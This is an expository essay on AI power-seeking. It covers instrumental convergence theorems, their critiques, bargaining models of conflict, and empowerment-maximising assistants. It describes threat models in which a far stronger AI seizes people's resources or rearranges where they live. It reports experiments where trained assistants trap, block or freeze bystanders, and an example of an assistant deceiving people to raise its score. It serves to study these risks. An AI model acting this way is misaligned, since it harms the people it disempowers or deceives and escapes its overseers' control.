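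Turner and colleagues proved a version of the claim that most goals favour power. Suppose a robot must choose between shutting down for good and entering a building, where it can settle in any of three rooms. It cares only about the long run, so it picks whichever of these four final places gives the most reward for staying. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four places. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so the robot avoids it in the other 18.

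Their theorems generalise this. If the final options that one choice leads to include a copy of those that another leads to, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leads to thousands of other possibilities. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghosts, although few resemble the game's own score.

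### Does this predict what agents will do?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees that power is useful for most goals but doubts that this always predicts behaviour. He considers an agent facing a series of choices and chance events, and measures its power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery gives a probability to each final outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because an agent that survives can still do nothing, which leads to much the same future as if it had been destroyed.

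Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Suppose a lottery will put Sally in one of ten rooms, and she can have either of two powers over it. With a veto, she rules out one room, and the other nine are equally likely. With a boost, she makes one room three times as likely as each of the others, so it has a one in four chance. A good room is worth 1 to her and a bad room 0.

| Sally's tastes | Value of the veto | Value of the boost |
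|---|---|---|
| Nine good rooms and one bad | 1 | 0.92 |
| One good room and nine bad | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Sally should take the veto if she is easy to please, so that she can avoid the one room she dislikes, and the boost if she is hard to please. The veto gives her slightly more empowerment, about 0.15 bits against 0.13, but she may still want the boost. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and also guarantee that an agent with unknown goals is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one.

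The difficulty mostly disappears for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Whatever the agent wants, that position is better than almost any other, so it is attractive unless the agent already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much in the attempt. But Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from instrumental convergence in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope for absolute power and pursuing it is risky.

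Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises a different objection, that an agent may find something useful and still not pursue it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires agents that would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and Thorstad argues that the usual defences support only much weaker claims.

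One defence is that training can give AI systems the wrong goals. An agent rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head, and an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will happen, but he sees no evidence that they will produce agents that care so little about people, or so much about something else, that they would accept the loss of all human control. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

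Turner (2022) had already answered this kind of reassurance in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*. An AI system may know exactly what people want and still act on a different objective. GPT-4o's reply shows that a language model, now an old one, can recognise a terrible plan, but it is weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do during a long task that it could finish faster by ignoring people's wishes.

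Thorstad also challenges the method of counting reward functions. Suppose we replace the robot's shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of nine harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that the robot can never leave. Nine of the twelve places where the robot can end up are now in Dreamland, so by the same counting it should go there three times in four. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would see little difference between these states and shutdown, the original count is weak evidence about shutdown too. The count depends on how finely we divide the states, as it did when Sally wanted a room to herself.

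The number of possible rewards that lead to power-seeking doesn't give the probability that training will produce one of them. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her, and it isn't mere luck that he doesn't have the opposite preference. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though they think it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Turner's thesis extends the results from perfect decision-makers to many other decision-making procedures, and shows that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. This answers the objection that real agents are not perfect, but it doesn't show which settings training will select.

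Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. But he points out that the exact probability matters little to whether we should worry, since even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be alarming.

### Where rivalry comes in

Suppose Sally can settle in any of four places, and she can double this number either by learning to swim to four islands or by seizing the four places where Bob lives. The theorem counts only her options, so it treats these two choices alike and can't be used to tell whether her gain leaves Bob worse off. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that farsighted agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Turner's thesis notes that resources are limited.

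In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Turner tries to connect power-seeking to harm. He conjectures that "Unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A goal is unaligned if some of the best ways of pursuing it don't do what people want. A catastrophe for people is something that destroys their ability to get what they want.

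Turner illustrates the competition with two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Most goals Ogre might have require resources, and Giant would stop Ogre from using them. Ogre can gain power by dethroning Giant, since they can't both be king. Turner adds that most agents don't seek only power, but that the same competition for resources usually applies. This may well be right, but the example assumes that both agents need the same scarce resources and that whoever holds them will keep the other out. It doesn't show how often these assumptions hold.

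The conjecture is also easy to misread. One reader compared it to saying that people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, which doesn't mean they would be fine if they had oxygen. The reader suggested a clearer version, that if the best plan for a non-malicious goal would be catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. This explains catastrophes without predicting how common they are. Turner also considers only a single clever AI system, not the effects of many people deploying similar ones.

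*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources that an agent can take from places where others live, which the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not. The universe in this model consists of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. The agent's score is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states.

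Suppose an agent doesn't care what happens in one region but can get more resources out of it than it puts in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if the agent needs these resources to do better elsewhere, every optimal plan involves taking them. The same is true if the agent cares a little about the region but would gain more by taking the resources than it would lose there.

They illustrate this with the Bit Universe, where every region is a row of zeros and ones. The agent can burn any bit, which destroys it permanently and yields one unit of energy. It can then spend a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one. Suppose some people live in a region that reads 0101, which is how they like it, and the only other region reads 0000. The agent wants as many ones as possible in the other region and doesn't care about the people's region.

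The agent does better by burning all four of the people's bits than by leaving them alone. Burning them gives it enough energy to turn all four of its own zeros into ones. If it left the people alone, it could burn two of its zeros and turn the other two into ones. It would still burn the people's bits if it valued a one in their region a quarter as much as a one elsewhere. If it valued a one there twice as much as elsewhere, it would leave the people with 1111. In every case, the people lose the 0101 they wanted.

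Benson-Tilsen and Soares treat other agents as part of the regions, and their model covers them only to the extent that the main agent can predict how each region will respond to its actions. No agent in the model can negotiate or form an alliance. The paper leaves to future work the case where several similarly powerful agents compete for resources.

The model's resources are also rivalrous, since a burned bit can't be used again and each resource can serve only one region at a time. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that these resources can also stand for technology, but a technology such as Sally's plan for a boat can be useful in any number of places at once. The model therefore shows what a powerful agent would do with undefended rivalrous resources, but not that all useful resources are rivalrous.

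Tarsney says that power, as he defines it, isn't inherently rivalrous. He imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would agree. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the pizza. That power rests on a prediction that the others will give in, and none of them could guarantee the same result if the others became stubborn. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. He leaves open when an agent would benefit from disempowering the rest.

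Power-seeking agents may not always benefit from clashing. Thorstad cites an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that an agent that wants to keep its options open might lose some of them by disempowering people, because it would have fewer agents to interact with. For example, Sally and Bob needed each other to lift the gate out of their yard, and neither would have gained by locking the other up.

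### Why fight when they could divide?

Two agents that want the same scarce thing don't have to fight over it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when both sides lose lives and resources by fighting.

Suppose Sally and Bob both want the same 100 litres of petrol. If they fight, Sally wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes all the petrol, and each suffers damage worth 10 litres. Fighting is therefore worth 60 − 10 = 50 litres to Sally and 40 − 10 = 30 litres to Bob. Both are better off splitting the petrol than fighting if Sally gets more than 50 and less than 70 litres.

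In general, let p be Sally's chance of winning, and let a and b be the costs of fighting to Sally and Bob, as shares of the prize. Sally prefers to fight if she would get less than p − a, and Bob prefers to fight if she would get more than p + b. The range between these limits is a + b wide, which is what they save together by not fighting.

Dividing the petrol is constant-sum, but a fight would leave Sally and Bob with only 80 litres' worth between them. The whole situation therefore isn't constant-sum, so the power-scarcity theorem doesn't apply. They are opposed on how to split the petrol, but they agree that it would be better not to fight.

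This reasoning assumes that both sides know the odds, that neither enjoys taking risks, and that they can divide the prize however they like. Fearon identified three reasons why rational opponents might still fight. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the prize may be indivisible.

Private information can lead to a fight when Sally doesn't know how strong Bob is. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to be weak or strong. She would win a fight with probability 0.6 if he is weak and 0.2 if he is strong. She makes one offer, and he either accepts it or fights. Bob will accept 30 litres if he is weak, but he wants at least 70 if he is strong. If Sally offers 70, she is sure to keep 30. If she offers 30, she keeps 70 if he is weak, and if he is strong they fight, which is worth 20 − 10 = 10 to her. This averages 40 litres,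 so she offers 30, and they fight half the time.

A strong Bob would like to prevent the fight by telling Sally how strong he is. But a weak Bob would make the same claim, because he would get 40 more litres if she believed it, so Sally has no reason to trust either of them. Bob can convince her only by doing something that would be impossible or not worthwhile if he were weak.

### Promises, growth and gates

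Agents may also fail to reach a deal because they can't make binding promises. Suppose 100 litres of petrol arrive every day for five days, and a fight on any day decides who gets all the petrol from then on. Sally has a 0.6 chance of winning a fight with Bob today, but Bob is getting stronger, and from tomorrow her chance will be 0.2.

Fighting today is worth 0.6 × 500 − 10 = 290 litres to Sally and 0.4 × 500 − 10 = 190 to Bob, so both would prefer a deal that gave her 300 of the 500 litres. But she can get at most 100 of these today, and for the other 200 she would have to rely on Bob's promise. Tomorrow he could get 0.8 × 400 − 10 = 310 litres by fighting, but only 200 by keeping his word, so he would leave her at most 90. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 90 = 190 litres to her, less than the 290 from fighting, and she attacks today, although both know the odds and the petrol is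 easy to divide. A similar fear made Sally turn down a joint project that would have made Bob richer than her.

Large, sudden shifts in power are more dangerous than gradual ones. If Sally's chance of winning fell only to 0.5 tomorrow, Bob would have to leave her up to 210 litres later, which together with today's 100 would be better for her than fighting. Such shifts may be a particular problem with AI systems, which Turner notes could run copies of themselves on thousands of machines.

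Whoever gives up a chokepoint also gives up bargaining power, which makes promises made in exchange for it harder to trust. Suppose Bob asks Sally for the gatehouse on a bridge. She would win a fight with probability 0.6 while she holds it, but with probability 0.2 if he held it. He may want it only to collect tolls, and he may offer her a good price, paid over the next few days. But once he has the gatehouse, he can force her to accept less. She should therefore refuse to sell unless she gets nearly all the payment in advance, even if the tolls are worth much more to him than to her.

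A chokepoint can also reward whoever moves first. Suppose Sally and Bob are dividing 100 litres and nobody holds the gate yet. If Sally attacks first, she seizes it and wins with probability 0.75, but if Bob attacks first, she wins with probability 0.45. Fighting costs each of them 10 litres, so attacking first is worth 75 − 10 = 65 litres to Sally and 55 − 10 = 45 litres to Bob. These add up to 110 litres, so no division of the 100 can satisfy both. If the gate mattered less, and Sally's probability of winning were 0.65 when she attacked first and 0.55 when Bob did, these values would be 55 and 35, and they could find a deal. No peaceful division can satisfy both sides when the advantage of moving first is larger than the total cost of fighting.

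Some prizes can't be divided. If Sally and Bob both want the only house on the lake and only one can have it, whoever gets nothing would rather fight. But Sally could take the house and give Bob 40 litres of petrol in exchange, or they could each have it for part of the year. Fearon thought indivisible prizes were a less convincing explanation for war than the other two, because states can usually find arrangements like these.

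They could also draw lots, giving Sally a 60% chance of getting the house. If the house is worth 100 litres, the draw is worth 60 litres to her and 40 to Bob, which is better for both than fighting. But the loser would be tempted to fight anyway, so the draw works only if both can commit to accepting the result.

An outside authority can help with this. If a court enforces Bob's promise to deliver 200 litres, Sally has no reason to attack before he gets stronger. States have no such court above them, and agents powerful enough to ignore courts would be in the same position.

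### Trade and a bigger resource base

Agents at peace can also trade, which gives them a further reason not to fight. Benson-Tilsen and Soares discuss several writers who expect the gains from trade to restrain powerful AI systems. One of them, Hall, argued that such systems would behave ethically to benefit from trade and comparative advantage.

Comparative advantage means that two agents can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose Sally can catch 20 fish a day or chop 10 bundles of wood, while Bob can catch 4 fish or chop 4 bundles. If Bob gives Sally 2 bundles for 3 fish, he gains a fish, because he could have caught only 2 in the time it took him to chop the wood. Sally also gains a fish, because chopping the 2 bundles herself would have taken the time she needs to catch 4.

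But this compares trading with leaving each other alone. If Sally could take over Bob's part of the shore, she would catch 6 more fish a day and lose the 1 fish a day she gains from trade. Even if driving him out used up 30 fish, she would recover them in six days. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that agents in their model will trade and cooperate only as long as they gain more that way than by force.

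The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that agreement should be easier if advanced technology greatly increases the resources available. Most of what anyone could gain would then come from the growth, and seizing a larger share would add little by comparison.

Suppose Sally and Bob have one unit of resources each, and Sally values every tenfold increase in her resources equally. If technology multiplies the total by 1,000, she will have 1,000 units by sharing equally and 2,000 by taking everything. Sharing gives her three tenfold increases, and taking everything would add only about 0.3 of another. If she would end up with a tenth of a unit after trying to take everything and failing, she should try only if her chance of success is above about 93%.

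| How Sally values resources | Chance of success she needs, with 2 units in total | With 2,000 units in total |
|---|---|---|
| Each tenfold increase is worth the same | 77% | 93% |
| Each extra unit is worth the same | 47% | 50% |

Drexler's argument works well for an agent whose goals have diminishing returns, as many people's do, since a second fortune usually changes someone's life less than the first. It does little for an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and values the billionth as much as the first. Such an agent still has a reason to avoid a damaging fight, but growth in the total resources doesn't make it much more willing to share them. In Delgado-Vega and Lee's model, where agents also valued every unit equally, having more to divide even led them to start grabbing.

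The result in the table also depends on how much the loser keeps. If the loser always kept a twentieth of the total instead of a tenth of a unit, Sally would need a 77% chance of winning in both cases, because growth would make losing less bad as well as making sharing more attractive.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that an agent that always benefits from more resources would take nearby resources as well as distant ones. They are responding to a simpler version of the argument, that powerful machines would ignore people because there is so much energy elsewhere. Each square metre of land on Earth receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, and they estimate that the living matter there stores about ten times that much energy on average. They argue that people would be safe from such an agent only if collecting this energy used more resources than it gained.

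### When one side is far stronger

Fearon's model shows when two sides can avoid a fight, but it doesn't guarantee that both will do well. Suppose Sally would win with probability 0.95, and each side would still lose 10 litres by fighting. Fighting is then worth 5 − 10 = −5 litres to Bob, so he would rather give her all 100 litres and be left with nothing than fight.

A far stronger agent might not negotiate. Suppose Sally would win a fight 999 times in 1,000 and would use up only a tenth of a litre in fighting. Fighting is then worth 99.8 litres to her on average, and no deal could give her more than the full 100. If negotiating with Bob and checking that he kept the deal were more trouble than the extra 0.2 litres is worth to her, she would take the petrol.

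Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point about an AI system with what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that no one could effectively resist it. Such a system would rearrange the places where people live if it could get far more that way than by trading with them and had no reason to care about them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade might be the easiest way for a machine to get resources from people, but only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

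Tarsney's analysis makes this more worrying. Among agents of roughly equal strength, power-seeking is hard to predict and both sides lose a lot by fighting. An agent within reach of near-absolute power is the most likely to be tempted by it and has the least need to bargain. Carlsmith's argument concerns agents of this kind, so the losses that deter evenly matched opponents from fighting protect people less against them.

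Weaker agents may still be able to protect themselves by making an attack use up a lot of the attacker's resources. On his website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro describes agents that make themselves so complicated that a competitor would have to waste resources on understanding and fighting them. Some problems seem much easier to set than to solve, so a weak agent might be able to drain a strong one's resources this way. He thinks this could let some weaker agents coexist with stronger ones, and that the waste on all sides gives everyone a reason to prefer peace.

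In the petrol example, suppose Bob can't improve his 5% chance of winning but can raise Sally's cost of fighting to 20 litres. Fighting is then worth 75 litres to her, so she would rather let him keep up to 25 litres than attack. But he has to be able to carry out his threat and convince her that he would, even though fighting is worse for him than surrender.

A far stronger agent might also hold back because it cares about people. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, it would have to value what happens to them more than what it could gain by taking their resources. Even that may not be enough. The agent that valued ones in the people's region twice as much as ones elsewhere still replaced their 0101 with 1111, because it didn't care what the people there wanted.

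## Can an assistant empower one person without disempowering another?

A machine acting on the people's actual goals would have left their 0101 alone. But people's goals are hard to infer from their behavior, and a machine that infers them wrongly can make things worse. Some researchers therefore want machines to increase a person's empowerment and let her decide how to use it.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared two assistants on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person and the assistant could move them. The goal-inferring assistant estimated from the person's moves which square she was heading for and helped her get there. The empowerment-maximising assistant ignored her goal and tried to increase the number of different states that she and the blocks could end up in.

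When blocks surrounded the person at the centre of the grid, the goal-inferring assistant always succeeded if it considered only two possible goals and one was correct. It succeeded in 55% of trials if her true goal was missing from its list, and in 50% if it had to consider every square. It failed by putting a block on her goal. She then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new clue, so both got stuck. The empowerment-maximising assistant succeeded every time, but she took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 with the goal-inferring assistant at its best.

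Du and colleagues also tested an assistant with real people steering a simulated moon lander. The assistant used a quick approximation of empowerment and learned to keep the lander stable, and the players succeeded more often. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* extends the approach to a two-player cooking game and advises care in choosing whose empowerment to maximise.

That choice matters because moving a box out of one person's way can put it in another's. Suppose a box stands in front of Sally's door, and the only free space for it is in front of Bob's. If her assistant moves the box, Sally can reach eight rooms instead of one and gains 3 bits. Bob can now reach one room instead of eight and loses 3 bits. An assistant that counts only Sally's options can cause this loss without having any goal that involves Bob.

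### Measuring the bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues study this situation with an assistant, the user it works for, and a bystander. Their everyday example is a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms, leaving the rest of the team nowhere to meet.

To measure the harm, they estimate the bystander's effective empowerment at each moment and add it up over time, with later moments counting slightly less. Call this total J. They calculate it once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant in the same world. The bystander's disempowerment is

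D = J(with the reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant).

If D is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which this must happen. Call an action a trade-off if, compared with what the reference assistant would do, it raises the user's present and future empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least δ bits. Let η be how many more times the trained assistant takes such actions than the reference assistant, again with later times counting less. Let ε be the most that the bystander could gain from all the other differences between the two assistants. The bystander is certain to lose overall if

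η × δ > ε.

For example, if the trained assistant makes three extra trade-offs that each reduce the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.5 bits, and the bystander gains at most 1 bit elsewhere, the bystander's net loss is at least 0.5 bits.

The proof only subtracts the largest possible gain from the smallest possible loss. It doesn't use the user's gain, although that gain explains why an assistant trained to help the user would choose these actions. The theorem also takes the number of trade-offs as given, so nobody can use it to predict from a floor plan whether a bystander will lose.

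Closing a bottleneck, as Bob did at the bridge, is a special case. It is a trade-off when it reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least δ bits and also helps the user.

### Four hundred layouts

Yang and colleagues tested how often assistants disempower bystanders on 400 random layouts, each a 5 by 5 grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander followed the shortest path to their own goals, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. Neither could pass through a box. The researchers gave assistants four levels of ability and used 100 layouts for each. They trained one assistant to maximise the user's empowerment and another to help the user reach an inferred goal.

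| What the assistant can do | Layouts where the bystander lost: empowerment-maximising | Layouts where the bystander lost: goal-inferring |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar rates of disempowerment when the assistant could move only nearby boxes, and the differences were not statistically significant. The differences were large for the more capable assistants. In the last row, the goal-inferring assistant disempowered the bystander in 96 of the 100 layouts and the empowerment-maximising one in 27. So in at least 69 layouts, only the goal-inferring assistant disempowered the bystander, which means the walls and boxes alone didn't make the loss inevitable there. The rates don't measure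 how well each assistant helped the user, so the user may have received less help when the bystander was not disempowered.

Rates near 50% are harder to interpret. The definition counts any loss, however small, so an assistant whose side effects were as likely to help the bystander as to harm it would score about 50%. The 96% rate is much stronger evidence of a systematic effect than the 43% or 49% rates.

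A more capable assistant did not always do more harm. The empowerment-maximising assistant's rate of harming the bystander fell from 56% to 31% when it could move any box instead of only nearby ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that having more ways to help the user made it less likely to harm the bystander.

### Blocking, trapping and freezing

The researchers looked closely at the layouts with the most disempowerment and found a different cause at each level of ability.

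The empowerment-maximising assistant, which could push boxes but not pull them back, pushed them towards the bystander's goal. It then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to get there. The goal-inferring assistant did not do this.

An assistant that could also pull boxes built a bottleneck by moving boxes from the sides of the grid to make a narrow gap. It then stood in the gap until the user came that way. This didn't happen in every training run.

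When the assistant could move any box, the most affected bystander started out trapped in a corner. The user's goal never appeared there, so the assistant had no reason to let the bystander out. The goal-inferring assistant neglected the bystander more severely than the empowerment-maximising assistant did, because it optimised only for the user's goal. The empowerment-maximising assistant gave some weight to the corner as a place the user might go.

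The assistant that could freeze people did so repeatedly when the bystander tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove it. The empowerment-maximising assistant estimated the user's options assuming the bystander would move at random, so it already allowed for these movements. This hypothesis may not be the whole explanation, because a bystander moving at random also interferes with the user's control. An assistant maximising this control could still gain by freezing the bystander.

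### Compared with what?

Whether leaving someone in a corner counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline. With an assistant that never touches the box, the trapped bystander is worse off than with one that acts at random and sometimes moves the box by accident, but no worse off than with no assistant.

The baseline may also explain part of the 27%. A random assistant that can freeze people presumably does so sometimes, so an assistant that never froze anyone would look good by comparison, even if it did nothing else for the bystander.

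The researchers' estimate of empowerment is also cruder than their definition. To calculate it, they try each of a person's possible first moves while everyone else moves at random, then let everyone move at random for two more steps. The trained assistant therefore affects the estimate only through the situations it has already created. If it stood ready to block the bystander in every direction, the bystander would lose control under the definition, but the estimate would mostly not reflect this. A passage that the assistant had closed four steps away from the bystander would also not affect the estimate until the bystander came closer.

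The bystanders in these tests can't adapt by learning to keep away from the assistant, asking it to move, or getting an assistant of their own. If they could, some might recover part of their loss, but two assistants working for different people might also block each other's users. The layouts were also unusual because the researchers generated them so that the user started out boxed in. The rates therefore describe situations where the assistant has to move things to be useful, not shared spaces in general.

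### Working for both people

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, which they called joint empowerment. They tested it on a separate set of 110 layouts, in which people had to fetch a key before they could score at their goals.

An assistant working only for the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of these layouts. In 52% of the 106, the joint assistant gave the bystander more empowerment than the user's assistant had, and in the rest it made no significant difference. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward with the joint assistant than with the user's assistant, and the user earned less. In one layout the researchers describe in detail, both people still did better than with a random assistant. The researchers didn't work out the frontier, so it is unclear how much of the user's loss was unavoidable.

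Yang and colleagues credit joint empowerment to van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), but in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* the term means the empowerment of the whole group treated as a single agent, with one channel from everyone's combined actions to the next state. This definition suits the 2020 paper's aim of training agents that share a reward.

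The difference between group and individual empowerment matters for people with separate lives. When Sally and Bob both flipped their switches at random, they controlled the staircase lamp completely as a pair but not at all as individuals. An assistant that maximised the group's empowerment would have no reason to help either of them control the lamp individually.

### Adding up several people's power

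Even if we measure each person's empowerment separately, we still need a rule for combining the results. Suppose Sally's assistant controls the locks in a building she shares with Bob, and has four possible plans. The simplest rule is to add Sally's bits to Bob's, as the joint assistant does. A weighted sum could count Sally's bits three times, because the assistant works for her. A third rule counts only the bits of whoever has fewer.

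Heitzig and Potham propose a rule between these extremes. Let X be the number of goals a person can reach, with unreliable ones counting for less. If everything is certain, X is simply her number of options. The AI system's score at each moment is

U = −(1/X₁^ξ + 1/X₂^ξ + …)^η,

with one term for each person. The number ξ sets how strongly the rule resists inequality between people, and η does the same for inequality between one moment and another. Heitzig and Potham choose ξ = 1. For a single moment, η doesn't affect which plan scores best, so the table sets it to 1 as well.

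| Plan | Sally's options | Bob's options | Sum of bits | Sum with Sally's bits tripled | Bits of the worse-off person | Heitzig and Potham's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 1 | 7 | 21 | 0 | −1.01 |
| B | 64 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 2 | −0.27 |
| C | 16 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 3 | −0.19 |
| D | 9 | 9 | 6.3 | 12.7 | 3.2 | −0.22 |

Each rule picks a different plan. The weighted sum picks A, which leaves Bob with only one option. This rule always counts one bit of Sally's empowerment as much as three of Bob's, even if those three are all he has left.

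B has the highest plain sum. Adding bits is the same as multiplying the numbers of options, so maximising the sum favours sharing to some extent. But A and C have the same sum, although Bob has no choice in A.

Priority to the worse-off person picks D. Compared with C, this takes seven options from Sally to give Bob one more.

Heitzig and Potham's rule picks C. A person with one option lowers the score by 1, a person with two lowers it by a half, and a person with 128 lowers it by less than a hundredth. The assistant's main incentive is therefore to help whoever has the fewest options, but the rule still counts what others lose. With ξ at 0.1, the rule would pick B, as the plain sum does, and with ξ at 6 it would pick D.

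The four rules lead to different choices only because each of these plans gives one person more options and the other fewer. If the assistant found a plan that gave Sally 128 options and Bob 16, it would choose that plan under all four rules. Making the assistant better at finding such plans may help Bob as much as changing the rule.

None of these rules depends on what Bob had before. If he started with 8 options, plan C leaves his empowerment unchanged. If he started with 16, it disempowers him by one bit, and Heitzig and Potham's rule still selects it. The assistant could instead help Sally as much as possible without taking Bob below his starting point. It would then also choose C if he started with 8, but if he started with 16, none of the four plans would qualify and Sally would get no help. Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*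 that an AI system forbidden to let total human power fall may similarly have no way to comply.

### Protecting the last choice

The 2026 paper derives the form of the rule from a list of requirements. One is anonymity: it shouldn't matter who has which amount of power. This excludes the triple weight, so an assistant built this way would not favour Sally over a stranger, even if she had paid for it. Another is that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one should count as an improvement. A third is that some losses should be too serious for any gain to one other equally powerful person to make up for them.

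Setting ξ to 1 protects a person's last choice between two options. Taking one of them away lowers the score by a half. If another person also has two options, giving her more always raises the score by less than a half. Smaller losses are easier to offset. If Bob has 20 options and loses one, the rule allows this if someone else with 20 options gains two, or if someone with 40 gains five.

But this protects Bob's last choice against only one other person's gain. Suppose Bob, Carol and Dan have two options each, and a plan would leave Bob with one while raising Carol and Dan to five each. The sum of the terms falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so the assistant would take Bob's last choice away. The 2026 paper shows that to rule this out for k other people who start with two options, 2^ξ must be at least k + 1. A ξ of 2 protects Bob against two or three others, and a ξ of about 20 protects him against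 a million. With a ξ that high, the rule gives nearly all the weight to the worst-off person.

Even this rule can favour concentrating a resource when small amounts are useless. Heitzig and Potham show that an assistant dividing a resource between two people will split it equally if each extra unit adds no more bits than the one before. If later units add much more than earlier ones, it may give everything to one person. Suppose Sally and Bob have eight litres of petrol between them, and each needs five to reach the nearest town. If they get four each, neither can go anywhere, and the score is −2. Giving all eight to one person gives that person five options and raises the score to −1.2. With 36 litres, the assistant would split them evenly.

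### Side effects of the aggregate

An assistant can also raise the total by deceiving people. In Heitzig and Potham's example, two people each decide whether to insist on getting their way. If both give way, each has a 3/4 chance of reaching their goal. If only one insists, that person is certain to succeed and the other has a 1/3 chance. If both insist, each has a 1/6 chance.

In equilibrium, one person insists and the other gives way. Heitzig and Potham's measure squares each person's chance of success, so this outcome scores −10. If the assistant convinces each of them that the other will insist, both give way, and the score rises to about −3.6. The person who would have insisted is no longer certain to succeed, and both now believe something false. The 2025 paper suggests penalising the assistant for any difference between what people expect each other to do and what they do.

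The score also leaves out the assistant's own power. Suppose the assistant opens boxes of ten switches, and people can read the labels on only four switches in each box. It would hand over those four and keep the other six, because handing over the six would take time without increasing anyone's power. The assistant could end up with more control over the world than the people it serves, even though it never sought that control.

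It isn't yet known how the rule would divide power in practice. The 2026 paper acknowledges that it doesn't investigate how people influence each other's power, which is where rivalry between them would arise. The 2025 paper reports one experiment, in which a robot shared a small grid with one person, a locked door and no bystanders. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the person's way.
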